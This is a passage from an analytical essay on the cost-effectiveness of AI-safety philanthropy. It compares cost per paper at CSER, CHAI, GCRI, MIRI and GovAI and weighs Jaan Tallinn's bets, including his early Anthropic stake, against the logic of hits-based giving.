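Dividing spending by papers gives a crude price:

Cost per AI paper = spending × share spent on AI ÷ number of AI papers

In the 2021 review, Larks covered five AI papers that CSER researchers had led, none of which was technical alignment research. They were about competition law, how governments could monitor AI, cooperation between people worried about near-term and long-term harms, how AI might change international law, and how regulators should respond to new technology.

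If all of CSER's $1.3 million counts as a cost, each paper cost $260,000. If 45 per cent went on AI, the AI budget was $585,000 and each paper cost $117,000. The 45 per cent is an assumption based on Larks's guess of a little under half for 2017. A share of 30 per cent would give $78,000 a paper, and 60 per cent would give $156,000.

The same calculation for the other organisations counts only work that they led and that Larks described in the review.

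| Organisation | Spending counted | AI papers and posts | Cost of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSER, whole budget | $1.3 million | 5 | $260,000 |
| CSER, assumed AI share | $585,000 | 5 | $117,000 |
| Center for Human-Compatible AI | $1.25 million | 12 | $104,000 |
| Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, whole budget | $415,000 | 5 | $83,000 |
| MIRI | About $7.5 million | 4 | About $1.9 million |

By this measure MIRI was more than 20 times as expensive as the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, mostly because it decided in 2018 to keep most new research secret. Its four entries were a mathematical paper on inferring causes from data, two discussions involving its founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, and an announcement of a prize for training data. The table would not show an important discovery that MIRI had kept private, but in December 2020 MIRI announced that the research programmes it had begun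 in 2017 had been a disappointment, and most of its engineers left.

The Berkeley figure is too high for a different reason. Larks reviewed only the group's most interesting papers, but the group published many more, so the true cost per paper was lower. However, universities pay some of the salaries of the professors and students who wrote them, which raises the true cost.

Papers published in 2021 often came from work done in 2020, when CSER spent only $854,000. At that level of spending, its five papers cost about $171,000 each, or $77,000 if only the assumed AI share of spending is counted.

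A bigger weakness is that the table values every paper equally. Larks called one of CSER's five papers (on competition law) and one of MIRI's four (on causes) excellent, but none of Berkeley's twelve. An excellent paper therefore cost $7.5 million at MIRI and $1.3 million at CSER, or $585,000 counting only the AI share of CSER's spending. Few alignment researchers would accept the resulting ranking, which rests on one reader's taste and a single paper each from CSER and MIRI, but it is no more arbitrary than assuming that all papers are equally good.

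Policy work counts for very little in these calculations, and advice to officials is not counted at all. "Future Proof", for example, had co-authors at CSER, but Larks listed it under Oxford, which led it.

CSER's cost per AI paper was close to the Berkeley group's when only the AI share of CSER's spending is counted, which is some evidence that CSER was not unusually wasteful. But AI donors to CSER funded a very different kind of work, because its AI papers were all on law, policy and strategy.

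### Tallinn's other bets

Papers may not be the most important results of funding AI safety. The next table compares the Cambridge centres with other funded efforts by the kind of result each produced. It includes harms that critics allege, whether or not the allegations are true.

| Bet | Sum | Best result | Worst effect alleged | Position in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSER | Close to $200,000 from Tallinn in 2012 | Malicious Use report; help in winning the Leverhulme grant | Most of its work was not on AI | A small centre with a new master's course |
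| LCFI | Up to £10 million from the Leverhulme Trust, shared with partners | Ability profiles for AI systems; alignment research at Berkeley | Much of the money went on subjects with little bearing on catastrophe | Looking for donors after its main grant |
| MIRI | More than $600,000 from Tallinn by 2018 | Early mathematics of alignment; drawing people into the field | Inspired the founders of the companies now racing to build AI | Campaigns for an international halt |
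| Survival and Flourishing Fund | About $34 million in its 2025 round, mostly for AI | Support for many small safety groups | Leaves those groups dependent on one donor | Still making grants |
| Anthropic | Part of a $124 million round in 2021 | Research on what happens inside language models | Sped up the race to build advanced AI | Worth well over $1 trillion |

MIRI's best-known result from these years is logical induction, a 2016 method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet proved or disproved. For example, someone without time to calculate the trillionth digit of pi might reasonably give a 10 per cent chance that it is a seven, even though the answer is already fixed. Ordinary probability theory cannot represent this uncertainty, because it assumes that a reasoner already knows everything that follows from what it knows. Logical induction describes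 how a reasoner with limited time could improve such estimates. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, largely because this work impressed one reviewer. However, the leading AI companies do not build their systems on it, so its value for safety is still mostly theoretical.

MIRI may have mattered more through the people it brought together. Semafor's *The co-founder of Skype invested in some of AI’s hottest startups* dates Tallinn's interest in AI risk to March 2009, when he talked to Yudkowsky for four hours in a restaurant at San Francisco airport. Through MIRI he then met Dario Amodei, who later co-founded Anthropic. MIRI could therefore claim some credit for CSER, since Tallinn brought Yudkowsky's concern to Cambridge, and for Anthropic's first investment, though neither would appear in a count of its papers. If CSER's introductions and workshops are dismissed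 as impossible to measure, MIRI's influence through Tallinn should be treated with the same caution.

The same influence is the basis of the worst allegation against MIRI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone else to speed up the development of highly capable AI, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman had reasons to tease a critic, and other people would have founded AI companies eventually. But if the remark is even partly true, MIRI's largest effect was the opposite of what its donors paid for. CSER's critics do not accuse it of anything comparable, and it has too little influence on AI to have much chance of making it more dangerous.

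The Survival and Flourishing Fund spreads its money more widely. Several evaluators read the applications, and each estimates how much good an organisation would do with each additional sum of money. Software combines these estimates into a suggested division of the money, and the funders decide how much weight each evaluator gets. The process suits small groups that could use $100,000 well but not $5 million. Most recipients have other donors, so a single outstanding result is hard to credit to the fund. The recipients include MIRI and the centres, so these funding options overlap. CSER and AI: Futures and Responsibility received at least $480,000 through the fund over several years, which equals about 1.4 per cent of its 2025 round.

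### The investment in Anthropic

Anthropic is by far the largest of Tallinn's bets, and the only one in the table that could make him richer. Amodei approached Tallinn and other potential investors in early 2021, according to Forbes.kz's *Как Anthropic сделала одного из своих первых инвесторов миллиардером* (2026). Tallinn led the first round, which raised $124 million in total. The other investors included the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and the Center for Emerging Risk Research, according to the EA Forum.

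Anthropic was worth about $1.6 trillion at the end of its first week on the stock market (Dina, 2026, *Anthropic IPO leaves Menlo and Lightspeed with $25bn stakes each*). The value of Tallinn's stake is less certain. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev put his total assets at more than €10 billion in its 2026 rich list, most of it in Anthropic. After the flotation, *Anthropic Investor Jaan Tallinn Warns AI Could Cause Human Extinction Within Years* (Faisal, 2026) put the stake alone at about $18 billion, without naming a source. That would be a little over 1 per cent of the company, which is plausible for someone who led the first funding round and whose share later investors diluted.

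The outcomes that matter for AI safety are what Anthropic did and what Tallinn does with the money. Anthropic has a large alignment team and has published influential research on interpretability. In 2024, for example, its researchers found a pattern of activity in one of its models that represented the Golden Gate Bridge. When they strengthened the pattern, the model mentioned the bridge in almost every answer. If researchers could find and adjust a pattern for deception just as reliably, they would have a useful safety tool. In 2023 the company published a policy that requires stricter precautions for models with more dangerous abilities, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar policies soon afterwards.

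Critics within effective altruism argue that Anthropic's founders have sped up AI from the start and given flawed reasons for thinking this would make it safer. The company sells some of the world's most capable models, and competitors have to keep up with them. Its defenders reply that a safety-minded company at the frontier can set standards and study the most advanced systems, which outsiders cannot do. Both effects may be real, and no one can reliably measure the net effect.

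### What Tallinn thinks of his bets

Tallinn told Semafor in 2023 that his original plan had failed, even though the companies he had backed were flourishing. He has described his policy as roughly to invest in AI and spend the proceeds on making it safer. When critics ask why someone so worried about AI would fund it, he answers that prominent founders raise money easily, so ordinary venture capitalists would have funded Anthropic if he had not. He adds that faster progress in AI makes his gifts both more necessary and easier to afford.

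Tallinn has acknowledged that one version of the criticism is fair under functional decision theory, which says you should choose as if you were deciding for everyone who reasons the way you do. A single worried investor makes little difference to how fast AI develops, but a hundred who each invest for that reason may together make a large one. Tallinn has said he is open to a better policy.

In *Anthropic backer Tallinn on AI training*, Dina (2026) reports that by December 2026 Tallinn wanted a halt to training new models, though existing ones could stay in use. He told the BBC that he expected "extinction in the next few years" if people failed to keep AI under control. He cited the American government's decision to stop the public release of one of Anthropic's most advanced models as a step in the right direction. In the same week, Anthropic's chief science officer was arguing over how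 the industry should measure a limit on AI, and warned that a badly chosen one could push companies towards riskier training. Since a halt would probably cut the value of Tallinn's shares in Anthropic, his warning is more credible than one that served his interests.

Moskovitz has similar doubts. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes at length from The New York Times, which reported that he worried Anthropic and AI in general were advancing too quickly for society to control. He said that he and his wife had invested to promote safety. Two people who invested in the first round for that reason are thus among those most uneasy about how it turned out.

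### A closer comparison for governance

The Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), unlike MIRI and Anthropic, does the same job as the Cambridge researchers who study law and policy. It began as part of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and became independent in 2021, partly so that its founder, Allan Dafoe, could take a job at DeepMind. Larks thought its work was generally good and that the only possible drawback of leaving was losing a university's prestige. The move turned out well, because Oxford closed the institute less than three years later.

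At the end of 2021 GovAI had about $3.5 million, which it expected to last two to three years. That implies spending of between $1.2 million and $1.75 million a year, close to CSER's whole budget. Larks's review of that year has nine entries for GovAI, so each cost very roughly $130,000 to $195,000, which falls between CSER's two figures. The comparison is loose because the researchers did much of the work while they were still part of the Oxford institute, and at least one of the nine papers was about international crises in general, not AI. GovAI's budget also paid for a fair amount of governance research unrelated to AI, which Larks did not review.

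The papers were similar in kind too. In one, GovAI researchers asked what the failed 1946 American plan for international control of nuclear technology could teach people trying to control advanced AI. Larks doubted how much anyone could learn from negotiations in which perhaps neither side was sincere. CSER's historical comparisons, such as Sundaram's study of the Asilomar meetings, are open to the same doubt. The two groups also worked together, for instance on the 2024 paper about computing power.

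GovAI's main advantage for a donor focused on AI was probably that AI was its main subject, whereas at CSER it was one risk among several. Part of an unrestricted gift to GovAI would still have supported its other research. The evidence does not establish a difference between the two in cost or type of output. The Leverhulme grant also supported the Oxford institute where GovAI developed, although it is unclear how much of the money reached Dafoe's group.

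### Hits-based giving

Open Philanthropy popularised the term "hits-based giving" in 2016 for a strategy that resembles venture capital. A donor may accept that most gifts will achieve nothing because a few could achieve a huge amount, just as an investor may lose money on most new companies and still do very well if one becomes enormous. A standard example is the Rockefeller Foundation's early support for the research behind high-yield wheat, which helped to feed hundreds of millions of people.

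Suppose a donor makes 20 gifts of $200,000, the size of Tallinn's first gift to CSER, for a total of $4 million. If 19 fail completely and the other does good that the donor values at $10 million, the gifts together are worth two and a half times their cost. Someone who looked at one of the failures would learn almost nothing about whether the strategy was wise.

AI complicates this because a bet can also do great harm. The expected value of a gift is then

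*Value* = *pG* − *qH* − *C*

where *p* is the chance of a great success, *G* is the good it would do, *q* is the chance of a great harm, *H* is the size of that harm and *C* is the cost. A charity that distributes wheat seeds has a very small *q*. For a company that builds advanced AI, *q* and *H* may matter more than anything else in the formula, and people who agree about the company's achievements can still disagree about whether the total is positive.

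The strategy can also become an excuse, since its supporters expect most gifts to fail and can say that any failure is consistent with it. To defend it, they have to point to an actual hit that was large, good, and unlikely to have happened without the money.

The Cambridge centres' results meet some of these conditions but not all. The Lords inquiry into risk owed a lot to Rees, but it was a modest success and mostly not about AI. The Bletchley summit and the AI Security Institute were large results, but they would very probably have happened without the centres. Among the research results, the ability profiles come closest, but they measure what a system can do rather than whether it is safe. Further funding is another candidate, because Tallinn's seed funding may have brought in 4 to 15 times its own value. That is a good return for one gift, but far too little to offset a long series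 of failures.

Alignment-focused work has a clearer success. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, including Amodei, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by repeatedly showing a person two short clips and asking which looked more like a backflip. This took about 900 choices. Companies later used the same idea, learning from human preferences, to make language models follow instructions and refuse many harmful requests. The method is now used on a huge scale, and the people who developed it wanted to make AI safe. However, their employers paid for the work, not MIRI or Tallinn's charitable gifts. Critics also say it sped up the AI race by turning awkward research models into products that people would buy.

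Anthropic is large enough to be a hit. Tallinn has argued that other investors would have stepped in if he had not. If so, he is not to blame for any acceleration, but he also deserves little credit for the company's safety research. The argument does not extend to his profit, because a venture fund that bought his shares would have passed its gains to its own investors and not to a donor worried about AI. One per cent of an $18 billion stake would be $180 million, about six times what the two Cambridge centres had attracted by the time of REF 2021. Most of the safety work that money might fund is still to come, and it depends on a volatile share price and on there being enough time to spend the money.

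The Leverhulme Trust never had this choice, since it was not going to buy shares in a start-up. Tallinn didn't have it in 2012 either, nine years before Anthropic existed. He could have given CSER's $200,000 to MIRI instead, but it would have covered only five to six weeks of MIRI's spending at the 2017 rate, or about ten days at the 2020 rate. A gift of that size was much more likely to be decisive in Cambridge, where it helped to start an institution, even if CSER did less for alignment than MIRI's supporters hoped their own money would do.
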